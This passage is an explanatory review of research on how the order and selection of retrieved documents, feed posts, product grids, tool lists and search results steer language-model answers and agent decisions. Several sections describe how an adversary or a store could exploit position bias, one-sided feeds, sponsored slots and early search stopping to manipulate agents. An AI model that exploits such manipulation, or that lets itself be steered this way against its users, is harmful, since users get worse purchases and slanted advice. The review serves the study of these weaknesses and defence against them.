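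With the documents in rank order, all three models drew more on the first few, either because of position bias or because the better documents came first. When the researchers shuffled the documents, average influence became roughly equal across positions, even though the prompt still said the documents ran from most to least relevant. In another test, they put five random documents ahead of the search's top five, and influence moved toward the later positions in all 18 combinations of dataset, retriever and model. These results suggest that a document's influence depended mostly on its content rather than its position.

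Putting the top-ranked document first didn't guarantee that it influenced the answer either. On PopQA, that document was relevant more than 80% of the time. But when Llama was given the documents in rank order, the researchers counted the top one as largely ignored in over three quarters of questions.

The shuffled results may still show a slight primacy bias. Earlier position correlated slightly with greater influence in 17 of the 18 combinations, with a maximum correlation of 0.24 for Qwen on one dataset. Randl and colleagues consider these values too close to zero to show a systematic pattern. They also point out that their documents averaged only 50 to 90 words, so the models may have easily processed the whole input. A web page in an agent's input can be a hundred times as long.

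### When passages take sides

Passage order can do little to change the answer to a factual question if only one passage contains it. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) studied questions with two defensible answers. Some were about a political issue, with a liberal and a conservative answer. Others were about notable people in an occupation, with a man and a woman as the possible answers, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for philosophy. The model read two, three or five documents, each supporting one answer, and had to choose based on them.

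The researchers controlled how often each position held a document from each side. For five documents, they tried all 243 combinations of three settings per position. They scored the answers from −1, if the model always chose the liberal or male option, to +1, if it always chose the conservative or female one. Then they fitted a linear model:

$$R = L + \sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p E_p$$

Here R is the slant of the answers, E<sub>p</sub> is the average slant of the documents at position p, w<sub>p</sub> is the weight of that position, and L is the model's own leaning.

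On political questions, this simple formula explained 90% to 99% of the variation in combinations that the researchers had held out. It explained less on some of the gender questions, including only 40% for Gemma 2 9B with five documents, possibly because that model often refused to answer.

The weights differed between models and between topics.

| Model | Political questions | Gender questions |
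|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Early positions | Early positions |
| Gemma 2 9B | Early positions | Fairly even |
| Mistral 7B | Both ends | Fairly even |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fairly even | Late positions |

Each position mattered less when there were more documents, and some weights were negative in the five-document gender tests. The pattern of weights stayed largely the same on a second set of political questions. An adversary could therefore measure a model's weights on one set of questions and use them on similar ones, but an order that works for politics might fail on another subject.

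The formula also separates the effect of order from the effect of selection. If the model reads one document from each side, swapping them changes R by 2(w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>2</sub>), ignoring the sign. Replacing two documents from one side with two from the other changes R by 2(w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>). With illustrative weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the swap changes R by 0.4, so 20 answers in 100 switch sides. The replacement changes R by 1.6, so 80 in 100 switch. If the two weights were equal, order would have no effect, however strongly the model followed the documents.

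Selection did have large effects in these experiments. Llama scored −0.07 on the gender questions without any documents and −0.8 with one document from an ordinary search, the same as the search result itself.

### Selecting posts and ordering them

Usman's comparison of order and selection grew out of an earlier version of the same study. In spring 2026, Usman reported in *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* that changing the composition and order of a feed could steer an agent's later decision. The agent scrolled through a simulated social feed for ten turns. On each turn it read five short posts, then liked, shared or skipped each one and gave a one-sentence reason. Its recent reactions stayed in its input. Afterwards it advised a chief executive on whether to choose a full return to the office, a hybrid arrangement or a remote-first policy.

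Usman ran four small models 20 times with ordinary posts and 20 times with posts that all argued for returning to the office.

| Model | Remote-first after ordinary posts | Remote-first after office-leaning posts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Gemma 4-e4b | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen 3.5-2B | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Most of the changed answers moved to the hybrid option. The shift was larger when a different language model wrote the posts, and Llama then recommended remote-first in only 1 of 20 runs. The shift also grew with the number of office-leaning posts per turn. Llama always chose remote-first when none or one of the five posts leaned toward the office, and in 13 of 20 runs when all five did. The table shows a count of 10 for that same all-five setting, which gives an idea of the noise in samples this small.

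Similar feeds affected other decisions. After reading posts that argued for removing an approval step before software goes live, Llama chose to remove it in all 20 runs, compared with 11 after ordinary posts. For Gemma, the number rose from 0 to 15. But Gemma never chose to relax its access controls, and Llama never chose to adopt a risky piece of outside software. Usman concluded that a one-sided feed can change a model's decision when the model is unsure, but not when it strongly favors one option.

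The two feeds in each comparison contained different posts, so none of these comparisons could show the effect of order. Mixing three ordinary posts with two office-leaning ones on each turn restored Llama's remote-first answers to 19 of 20, and a one-sentence warning restored them to 17 of 20, but the mixing also works by changing which posts Llama reads.

The October revision, *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, measured the effects of selection and order separately. Selection moved Llama's choice by 0.68 steps, and the order of a balanced feed moved it by 0.06. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value for the order effect was 0.50, so a difference this large would be unsurprising if order had no effect.

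### What the null result covers

Usman's result is good evidence that, for Llama 3.2-3B and this question, selection mattered much more than the order of a balanced feed. It doesn't show that order had no effect. An average of 0.06 over 50 pairs of runs is a net total of three steps. If exactly three pairs differed and the other 47 matched, the 95% confidence interval for the share that order can move would be about 2% to 16%. Moves in opposite directions could also have cancelled out in the average.

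The Gemma result is less informative because the model chose the hybrid option whatever it read, and a test in which the answer never changes can't measure a weak influence. In the spring experiment, the same model had chosen remote-first in 8 of 20 runs after ordinary posts and had responded to the selection of posts. The reason for the difference is unclear, but Usman had warned that small changes in how the final question is asked can reveal or suppress a feed's influence.

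The comparison also covers only two ways of ordering the posts, with either the office-leaning or the remote-leaning side last. The gates' changing verdicts in Bounite and Iklassov's tests suggest that an adversary could search for an order that works on a particular case.

Reading in batches may also have affected the result. Before making its decision, Llama had reacted to 50 posts and written a reason each time, and its own comments were part of what it read. A model that receives ten passages in one input and has to answer immediately doesn't go through these steps. The posts were also synthetic and concerned a single workplace policy, so the result may not apply to an agent that compares products or reads search results.

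In the October revision, Usman also tested three tiers of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on six workplace decisions, varying which evidence the agents read as well as its order. The largest average shift was 0.40 steps, and none of the 18 effects was significant after adjustment for the number of tests. Stronger agents may be harder to influence even by selecting what they read, although the intervals around the largest shifts excluded zero before that adjustment. Testing order alone on these agents would take many more runs, because its effect is likely to be even smaller.

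## Does the order of a list change which option an agent picks?

Retrieved passages influence an agent's choice indirectly, through the answer the model draws from them. When an agent picks a product or tool from a list, each item is a possible choice, so a model that favors a position is more likely to pick whatever is there. Researchers have measured this in shopping, tool use, programming and hotel booking, with all the options visible at once. Position often had a larger effect in these tests than with real search results, but the size of the effect depended heavily on how much the options differed.

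### Eight products on a page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated online store called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* The agent receives a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, with their prices, ratings and review counts, and puts one in the cart. Its only instruction is to choose a good product for a typical person.

The researchers used eight categories of real products, from staplers to washing machines, and generated 500 pages for each. They shuffled the product positions at random on every page, so an advantage for one position can't come from better products being there. They also randomly changed prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". In August 2025 they tested three models released that year: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

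To separate position from everything else, they fitted a conditional logit model, which extends the two-option logistic choice to longer lists. Each product j gets a score V<sub>j</sub>, and softmax turns the eight scores into probabilities:

$$V_j=\beta_{\text{row}}+\beta_{\text{column}}+\beta_{\text{label}}+\beta_{\text{price}}\ln(\text{price}_j)+\beta_{\text{rating}}\,\text{rating}_j+\beta_{\text{reviews}}\ln(\text{reviews}_j)+\theta_j$$

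$$P(j)=\frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}e^{V_k}}$$

The term θ<sub>j</sub> covers everything that stays fixed about a product, such as its brand. Fitting the model finds the coefficients that make the agent's recorded choices most probable. A coefficient of 1 multiplies a product's odds by e, about 2.7, and a coefficient of 0 leaves them unchanged. The bottom row and the fourth column are the baseline, so their coefficients are 0 by definition.

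| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Column 1 | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Column 2 | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Column 3 | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| Column 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If GPT-4.1 sees eight identical products, everything except position cancels out of the formula. The top-left product scores 1.045 + 1.122 = 2.167, and e<sup>2.167</sup> is about 8.73. The bottom-right product scores 0, and e<sup>0</sup> = 1. The eight exponentials add up to 23.36, so the top-left product gets 8.73/23.36, or 37% of the choices, and the bottom-right product gets 1/23.36, or 4%.

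| GPT-4.1, identical products | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| Bottom row | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |

Without any position bias, each position would get 12.5%. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4 gives 27% for the second position in the top row and 3% for the bottom left. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the range is narrower, from 20% for the third position in the top row to 6% for the second in the bottom row. Putting a favored product at the top left would help an adversary a lot with GPT-4.1, but that position is about average for the other two models.

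These percentages are predictions from the fitted model, which assumes that row and column effects add together. The pages in the experiment held eight different products, and some were so unattractive to the AI models that no position helped. In a separate test that changed only the positions, the AI models never bought certain brands of stapler.

### A plain list and an updated model

A screenshot might cause its own biases, for example if a model reads some parts of an image more accurately than others. Allouah and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the same products as a plain text list in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Position still mattered, but its effect sometimes differed. Claude Sonnet 4 had slightly disfavored the left column of the grid, but in the list it strongly favored the first product, whose odds of being chosen were 7.5 times those of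 the eighth. If the products were identical, it would choose the first 30% of the time and the eighth 4% of the time. For GPT-4.1, those figures would be 27% and 9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested on a fifth as many lists, leaned toward the third product. Telling the models to ignore position did not remove the bias in either format.

Position bias can also change when a provider updates a model. The researchers began with a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google then replaced with an official release. In the preview, a product's odds of being picked were about 7% lower in the top row than in the bottom row, while in the official release they were about 80% higher. The official release also changed under the same model name, with its top-row coefficient rising from 0.344 in early August 2025 to 0.659 in late September. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change over those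 weeks. An adversary who relies on an old measurement could therefore choose the wrong arrangement.

### Tools that do the same job

Products usually differ in ways that could justify choosing one over another. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASBUSTERS*, looked for options without such differences. They formed ten groups of five tools from a large online marketplace. The tools in each group could all do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or translating text. For each group, they wrote 100 requests that any of the five tools could handle. They ran every request five times, moving the first tool to the end of the list after each run, so that each tool occupied each position once.

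A model with no position bias would choose from each of the five positions 20% of the time. The researchers measured the distance from that ideal as

$$\delta_{\text{pos}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i-\frac{1}{5}\right|$$

where P<sub>i</sub> is the share of choices that went to position i. The result is the share of choices that would have to move to another position to make all five equal. It is 0 for an even spread and 0.8 for a model that always takes the first tool. The same formula, applied to the tools instead of the positions, measures how much a model prefers particular tools wherever they appear.

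| Model | Released | Position bias | Tool preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2025 | 0.504 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2025 | 0.423 | 0.331 |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B | 2023 | 0.391 | 0.277 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 0.336 | 0.320 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 0.306 | 0.365 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 0.168 | 0.330 |

All seven models had some position bias, generally toward the top of the list. It was usually strong in groups where the model had no clear favorite and weak in groups where it did. Blankenstein and colleagues, who propose picking at random among suitable tools, conclude that models fall back on position when no tool stands out. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because a model that always picks the same tool will pick from every position equally often over the five rotations. A high score for tool preference therefore limits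 the score for position bias, and vice versa. The table gives averages, but a model can have almost no position bias for one kind of tool and a strong bias for another.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) used a simpler test with only two tools. The study mainly examined whether sales language in a tool's description makes agents choose it. In an exploratory experiment, Wang also showed five models two neutral listings that gave no reason to prefer either tool.

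| Model | Released | Choices of the first tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 97% |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2026 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 21% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about as biased toward the second tool as GPT-5.4 nano was toward the first. An adversary could control either model's choice about equally well by listing the desired tool first for GPT-5.4 nano and second for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

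Wang then ran a larger experiment on GPT-5.4 nano and mini, with preregistered hypotheses and analysis. Both models picked the first of two identical listings about 86% of the time, 72 percentage points more often than the second. Wang ran every trial in both orders. A model that picks the same tool in both orders picks once from each position and adds nothing to the gap, so at least 72% of the pairs must have flipped. This doesn't hurt the user when the two tools are the same, but the provider listed second loses most of its traffic.

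### Choosing a service while writing code

An agent that writes software often has to choose an outside service, for example to store files or send messages, and its user may have to keep using that service for years. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favor services from the company that made them or from one of that company's close partners. A Google model might choose Google's cloud storage over Amazon's. Some of the prompts listed the available services with a note that the order was arbitrary and not a ranking.

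In an experiment that varied the order of the list, coding agents writing a whole project of ten files used the affiliated company's service in 67.3% of the relevant code when it came first, 32.7% when it was in the middle and 30.2% when it was last. With different agent software, the figures were 53.1% for first and 26.5% for last.

They also removed the affiliated service from the list. The agents could still use it, but did so only 0.7% of the time, compared with 34.9% when it was on the list and the order was random. Moving the service from last to first changed its share by 37 points, slightly more than the 34 points it lost when removed. So order can matter as much as selection, unlike in Usman's test with social media posts, although an adversary who could only reorder the list couldn't have brought the share close to zero.

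The results were very different when the models wrote a single piece of code without acting as agents. On average, the affiliated service did no better when listed first than when listed last, but this average combined opposite biases.

| Model | Released | Listed first | Middle | Listed last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 2025 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 37.1% | 23.3% | 28.7% |
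| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 32.9% | 27.9% | 51.2% |
| Nova Pro | 2024 | 23.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| All four | | 28.9% | 23.9% | 32.2% |

GPT-5.4 mini used the affiliated service more often when the service was last in the list, but in Wang's experiments the same model nearly always chose the first of two equal tools. The position a model prefers can evidently depend on the task and the format of the list as well as on the model.

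Catal and colleagues did not determine why order mattered more in the agents' work. One possible reason is that an agent reuses its first choice. In their main experiment, once Gemini 2.5 Flash had picked a Google service for the first file, it chose Google services about 90% of the time in later files with unrelated jobs. If the order of the list affects that first choice, it could indirectly affect the rest of the project.

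### Models that book whatever comes first

Small models can choose an option because of its position, even when the options are clearly different. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 hotel-booking tasks, built from 179 real New York City hotels. Half the tasks had two hotels and half had three. Prices ranged from $45 to $1,650 a night, and each hotel had a star rating, a review score and several other details. Every model answered each task twice, with two of the hotels swapped the second time.

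Five models chose whichever of those two hotels came first at least 88% of the time, almost regardless of price or quality.

| Model | Released | Choices of the earlier hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2024 | 100.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 99.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2025 | 98.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 88.2% |

All five are small open-weight models. They gave valid answers, so formatting errors don't explain their preference for the earlier hotel. With randomness added to their word choice, four of the five still took the earlier hotel at least 89% of the time, and Qwen3 0.6B dropped to 52% only because its choices became close to random. If a booking site's customers used such models, the site could steer most of the bookings by choosing the order of the hotels.

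The other 23 models, which ranged up to GPT-5.4 (2026), responded to the hotels' features to varying degrees, but many still had a milder position bias. Mistral-Nemo 12B (2024) chose the earlier hotel 80.7% of the time, and some Gemma 3 models (2025) did so 56% to 66% of the time. Several Qwen3 models (2025) favored the later hotel instead, choosing the earlier one only about 20% of the time.

Kireyev also found that models with higher scores on a general capability index chose more consistently on the basis of price and quality (a correlation of 0.63 across 18 models). This suggests that reordering changes fewer of a stronger model's choices, at least when the options differ in ways the model can assess. Capability doesn't determine how a model chooses between equivalent options. GPT-5.4 mini was one of the models that responded to the hotels' features, but it chose the first of Wang's two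 neutral tools 97% of the time.

### What the first slot is worth in money

Percentages from different experiments are hard to compare because each experiment has a different mix of easy and close choices. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) expressed the advantage of coming first as a price. They showed models two product cards, usually for headphones, and asked which they would recommend to a customer.

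Across 14,976 trials, GPT-4o (2024) picked the first of two product cards 56.3% of the time. Many of those trials had an obvious winner, so order was less likely to change the choice. One product could cost up to 26% more than the other, or carry an extra sentence such as a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen it. When the extra sentence had little influence, the model picked the first card about 65% of the time.

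To measure how much the first slot was worth in price, the researchers used two identical products with no extra sentence. At equal prices, all seven models in the comparison chose the first product almost every time. The researchers then raised its price until each model chose it only half the time.

| Model | Price premium the first slot could carry |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.2% |
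| Claude Haiku | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% |
| Nova Micro | 80% or more |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% or more |

The OpenAI, Meta and Amazon models in this table all date from 2024. For $130 headphones, the first slot offset a price increase of about $1.30 with GPT-4o and $18 with GPT-4o mini. Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B hardly reacted to price, so the researchers never found a premium high enough to cancel the first slot's advantage. The lowest values are rough because the smallest premium reported for this test is 2%. GPT-4o had almost stopped choosing the first card at that premium, so its 1.0% figure is interpolated between 0% and 2%.

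GPT-4o chose the first of two equal products almost every time, but a price difference of a few dollars was enough to overcome this bias. A platform could decide which of two sellers gets the sale by listing one first when their offers match, but it couldn't use order alone to make GPT-4o pay much more for the same product.

Allouah and colleagues got far higher values from ACES. According to their fitted model, moving from the bottom row to the top offset a price increase of 113% for Claude Sonnet 4, 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For GPT-4.1, the position coefficient is 1.045 and the price coefficient is −1.612, so the price can rise by a factor of e<sup>1.045/1.612</sup> = 1.91 before the product's score falls back to its bottom-row level. The two highest values are partly extrapolations, since the random price changes in the experiment rarely exceeded 80%.

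The models and stores differ, but the discrepancy probably arises mainly because the products in ACES were not identical. Paying more is plainly a mistake when price is the only difference between two products, but a higher price is easier to justify when brand, rating and design differ too. Position can then influence the choice more.

The headphone tests contain some evidence for this. When one card said that audio experts recommended the product, GPT-4o accepted a price premium of 25.7% for it if it was listed first and 13.1% if it was listed second. If being listed first adds a fixed bonus, that bonus helps the recommended product in one order and its rival in the other, so it equals half the difference, or about 6%. The same calculation gives about 3% for the claim about 10,000 customers. Both are several times the 1.0% that Buecheler and colleagues measured when the products differed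 only in price.

The "Sponsored" label offsets part of what an advertiser gains by paying for a better position. In ACES, the label lowered a product's score by 0.135 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.248 for GPT-4.1 and 0.263 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A place in the top row raised the score by more than that for all three models, though only slightly more for Gemini.

### When a better option wins

A small difference in rating can cancel even a large position bias. In ACES, GPT-4.1's rating coefficient was 8.300 per star and the score gap between the top left and bottom right corners was 2.167, so a product at the bottom right needed only 2.167/8.300 = 0.26 more stars to match one at the top left. To offset the gap between the best and worst slots, a product needed 0.42 more stars with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.23 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" label would raise a product's chance of being chosen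 from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1 and to 43% with Gemini. Many marketplaces control these labels as well as the order, unlike an adversary who can only reorder the list.

Order matters even less if the agent has explicit requirements to meet. When Allouah and colleagues told the agent to stay within a budget or buy a certain color or brand, and only one product qualified, the newest models almost always found it wherever it was on the page.

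Wang's experiments show most directly how the effect of position depends on the choice the agent faces. The table shows the share of choices in which GPT-5.4 nano picked the first tool minus the share in which it picked the second.

| What distinguished the two tools | First minus second |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +72 points |
| Wording only, both equally suitable | +47 points |
| Only one covered the region or language in the request | 0 points |
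| One had too low a numeric limit, but its description praised it | −71 points |

In the third case, neither nano nor mini ever picked the unsuitable tool, so reordering the list could not have changed their decisions. The wording of a description can also outweigh position. When the second tool's description contained four kinds of praise, nano chose it 98% of the time, compared with 76% for a tool with a plain description in first place. Praise and first place had about the same effect on mini.

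The last row is an exception to the rule that fitness for the task matters more than position. In these trials, the user might need to email 120 people, and one tool allowed 500 recipients while the other allowed three. The weaker tool's description included praise. GPT-5.4 nano chose the capable tool about 85% of the time when it was listed second and about 14% when it was listed first, as calculated from the 71-point gap and an overall rate of 49%, which on its own looks like guessing. An adversary could have made nano fail at most of these tasks by putting the right tool first, the opposite of what the model's usual bias would suggest.

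Wang noticed this pattern only after running the experiment, and saw it in four kinds of task and for one small model. GPT-5.4 mini had a gap in the same direction, but of only 14 points. The errors were most common when the model had to convert units, such as when comparing a five-minute job with limits of 10 seconds and 30 minutes, or when the weaker tool fell only moderately short of what the task required.

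## Does order matter more when the agent searches step by step?

The agents that chose hotels and products could see every option at once. When an agent has to open pages one by one, the order of the results can also affect which page it opens first and when it stops. Several experiments have found large order effects in searching agents, but nobody has yet compared these agents under the same conditions with models that receive all the evidence at once.

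### How early stopping adds to position bias

Suppose two pages give conflicting answers and look equally reliable. The agent opens the top result and, with probability q, answers without opening the other. If it reads both, it sides with the first with probability b. Moving the wrong page from second place to first then raises the chance of a wrong answer by

$$q+(1-q)(2b-1)$$

With b = 0.6, an agent that always reads both pages has an order effect of 20 points. If it stops after one page 30% of the time, the effect rises to 44 points. Early stopping can therefore make an agent easy to steer even if its model has only a mild position bias.

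### Swapping two search results

Xiao and Yu tested this with small fictional worlds, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. In one world, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The right answer is Ines Ashdown, whom three documents name. Two other documents name Maren Morrow, and 15 are irrelevant. The first page of results always contains one document for each candidate and one neutral document. The two versions of a trial differ only in the order of the two candidates' documents.

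Each search or opened document used one of the agent's three tool calls per trial, so after one search it could open two documents before it had to answer. Xiao and Yu ran ten models on 200 worlds in both orders. For comparison, they gave each model all five relevant documents in full, without any search, and varied which one came first. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model gave the wrong candidate when a document for that candidate came first.

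| Model | Searching | All evidence at once | Searches that ended without a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
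| Claude Fable 5 | +9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

Order had a statistically clear effect during step-by-step search for every model except Fable 5, which returned so many empty responses that its true effect could be anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5 points. When the models received all the evidence at once, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect.

A low number in the first column doesn't always mean that the order had little effect on a model. GLM-5 usually replied that the sources conflicted, which Xiao and Yu count as not adopting the wrong answer. When the wrong document came first, GLM-5 chose an answer in only 17 of 198 trials, but at least 15 of those answers were wrong.

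It is easy to introduce a composition effect by accident. An earlier version of the experiment inserted a document at the top of the page instead of swapping two, which changed the set of documents on the page in 125 of the 200 worlds. In the 75 worlds where the set stayed the same, the measured effect was smaller for nine of the ten models, falling from 36 to 16 points for Opus 5.

### Not looking, or looking and still getting it wrong

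Xiao and Yu recorded which documents each agent opened, so they could separate two kinds of error: never opening the document that supports the right answer, and opening it but still answering wrong. The next table covers the trials in which the wrong document came first, and leaves out Fable 5. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Trials in which it opened the right document (of 200) | Wrong after opening it | Wrong without opening it | Share of wrong answers given after opening it |
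|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 193 | 69% | 29% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 198 | 41% | 100% | 98% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 181 | 66% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 165 | 34% | 51% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 190 | 16% | 100% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 192 | 4% | 100% | about 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175 (of 199) | 12% | 100% | 47% |
| Qwen3-Next | 159 | 22% | 100% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | 0% | 43% | 0% |

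Opus 5 opened the right document in fewer than a third of its trials, but it never gave the wrong answer after doing so. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always opened the right document and usually gave the wrong answer anyway. Making an agent read a second source might therefore fix Opus 5's problem but would do little about Sol's. However, the agents chose what to open, so the trials in which they opened the right document may differ in other ways from the trials in which they didn't. Some groups are also very small, such as the two trials in which Luna didn't open the right document.

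A separate experiment also suggests that more reading doesn't always help. The user suggested a wrong answer, and Xiao and Yu told some agents to look for evidence against their own leading hypothesis. With that instruction, Qwen3-Next opened such evidence 22.5 points more often and became 23.0 points more accurate, but MiniMax M2.5 opened it 7.0 points more often and became 10.5 points less accurate.

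### Why the comparison with full evidence is uneven

The searching agents' greater sensitivity to order in the first table may come from the evidence they saw rather than from searching itself. The models that received everything at once had three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one. A searching agent that opened both relevant documents on the first page had one for each side and no calls left to look for more. The documents' wording also gave little indication of which side was right. When Xiao and Yu showed Haiku 4.5 pairs of texts from opposing sides and asked which belonged to an unnamed class, it was right 59% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

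Position bias has the most influence in a tie, so much of the difference may come from the missing documents. A fairer control would give the model only the documents on the first page, in full and in both orders. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that their two conditions also differed in other ways. In the full-evidence condition, the model didn't have to open documents, and the remaining documents were shuffled separately for each order.

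The measure could also have missed an order effect in the full-evidence condition, because it doesn't count a refusal as adopting the wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the right answer in 141 of 200 trials when a right document came first and in 125 when a wrong one did. For GLM-5, the counts were 73 and 60. Refusals accounted for most of the drop in right answers. If the two orders are treated as independent samples, neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

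During search, the measure sometimes overcounted. It counted a response as choosing the wrong candidate whenever a grader marked the response incorrect and it contained that candidate's full name, even if the agent had chosen someone else. Xiao and Yu audited 155 responses, many of them picked because they looked doubtful, and found 20 such mistakes. Removing these mistakes reduced the effect for Opus 5 from 26 to 23 points.

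The documents were also only 17 or 18 words long on average. A real web page takes more effort to read, which might lead an agent to stop sooner, but it offers more clues about whether to trust it.

### From one result to the next query

In a longer search, the first document can also influence what the agent looks for next. In a separate study, *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Open Deep Research, a public agent that writes research reports, running on Qwen2.5-32B. For each of 36 debatable claims, they ran the agent twice on the same pool of documents, once with the supporting documents ranked first and once with the opposing ones first. Both runs began with the same query and made four searches each.

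By the fourth search, the queries differed in 63.9% of the pairs, and the agent had read a different sequence of documents in 75.0%. Random variation in the model can't explain this, because the software reused the model's earlier response whenever an input repeated exactly. Some of the query changes may have been trivial, however, since any difference in wording counted.

The researchers measured the effect on the evidence by scoring each document from −1 (opposes the claim) to +1 (supports it). The average score of the first two documents differed by 0.58 between the two rankings. In another experiment with up to ten rounds of search, the average differed by 0.96, so a longer search did not remove the effect.

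The researchers built part of this difference into the experiment, because their search software used the assigned ranking to select documents. The changes in the queries are better evidence about the agent, since the model wrote those itself. Xiao and colleagues measured what the agent read, not what it concluded in its report. An agent could read a one-sided set of documents and still report that the question was open.

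Their results on stopping are more reassuring. In a further experiment on medical questions, agents that could decide when to stop used about half of the ten available rounds. The researchers checked whether stopping early pushed the evidence for a question in the same direction across repeated runs. Agreement was about 0.1, where 1 is perfect, compared with nearly 0.7 for the agents' choice of documents. Early stopping may therefore do little systematic harm unless someone has arranged what comes first.

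### Does a larger search budget help?

An accident in Xiao and Yu's work suggests that the tight limit of three tool calls mattered for at least one model. Their earliest version checked the limit only once per turn, so an agent could exceed it by sending several calls together. The order effect for Opus 5 was 7 points under that rule and rose to 36 when they began to check every call. For most of the other models, the effect changed by less than 6 points, so extra calls don't help every agent.

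In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) gave agents many more steps, up to 250 per purchase. They built nine simulated marketplaces in which an agent browses, compares and buys products. No run reached that limit, so every agent stopped by its own decision. Each task had exactly one best product for the user's request.

In a general store with about 70 products per task, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort bought the best product in all 60 runs when the store did nothing to steer it. It did so in 45 of 60 runs when the store ranked its own preferred products first, and in 38 of 60 when the store put sponsored products near the top. The agent could still sort and filter the results, and all the product information remained true. Order was nearly the only thing that changed, but the ranking condition also changed the store's recommendation panels.

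The researchers also moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top. The agent then visited its page in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from 0. Since the agent already visited the page in most runs before the move, better visibility explains only part of the increase in purchases. The prominent position also changed how the agent judged the product, much as Sol still made errors after reading the right document.

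A harder version had 2,112 products on 88 pages. With neutral rankings, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort found the best product 90% of the time, even though that product was never on the first page of the default order. With all eight of the study's steering methods switched on, including sponsored slots, discount badges and hidden extra costs, it failed in all 50 runs, each time stopping on the first page and buying an acceptable but inferior product. This shows that an agent may stop searching early even when it has plenty of steps left and is able to find a better product. Because all eight methods were active, the result doesn't show what ranking alone would do at this scale.

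Li and colleagues call this premature search closure. Stopping after a few acceptable options makes sense if the first results are a fair sample, but a store that controls the ranking can exploit this. More reasoning helped in the smaller store. With all eight methods on, Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort.

They also tried to fix the stopping rule directly by giving the agent an optional tool to check, before buying, whether it had searched enough. On the 88-page tasks, this tool alone raised success from 0% to 66.7%, and adding a fixed written summary of the user's request raised it to 80.0%. A prompt with similar advice reached only 13.3%, although it lengthened the agents' runs nearly as much. Each condition had only 15 runs, but the differences are large.

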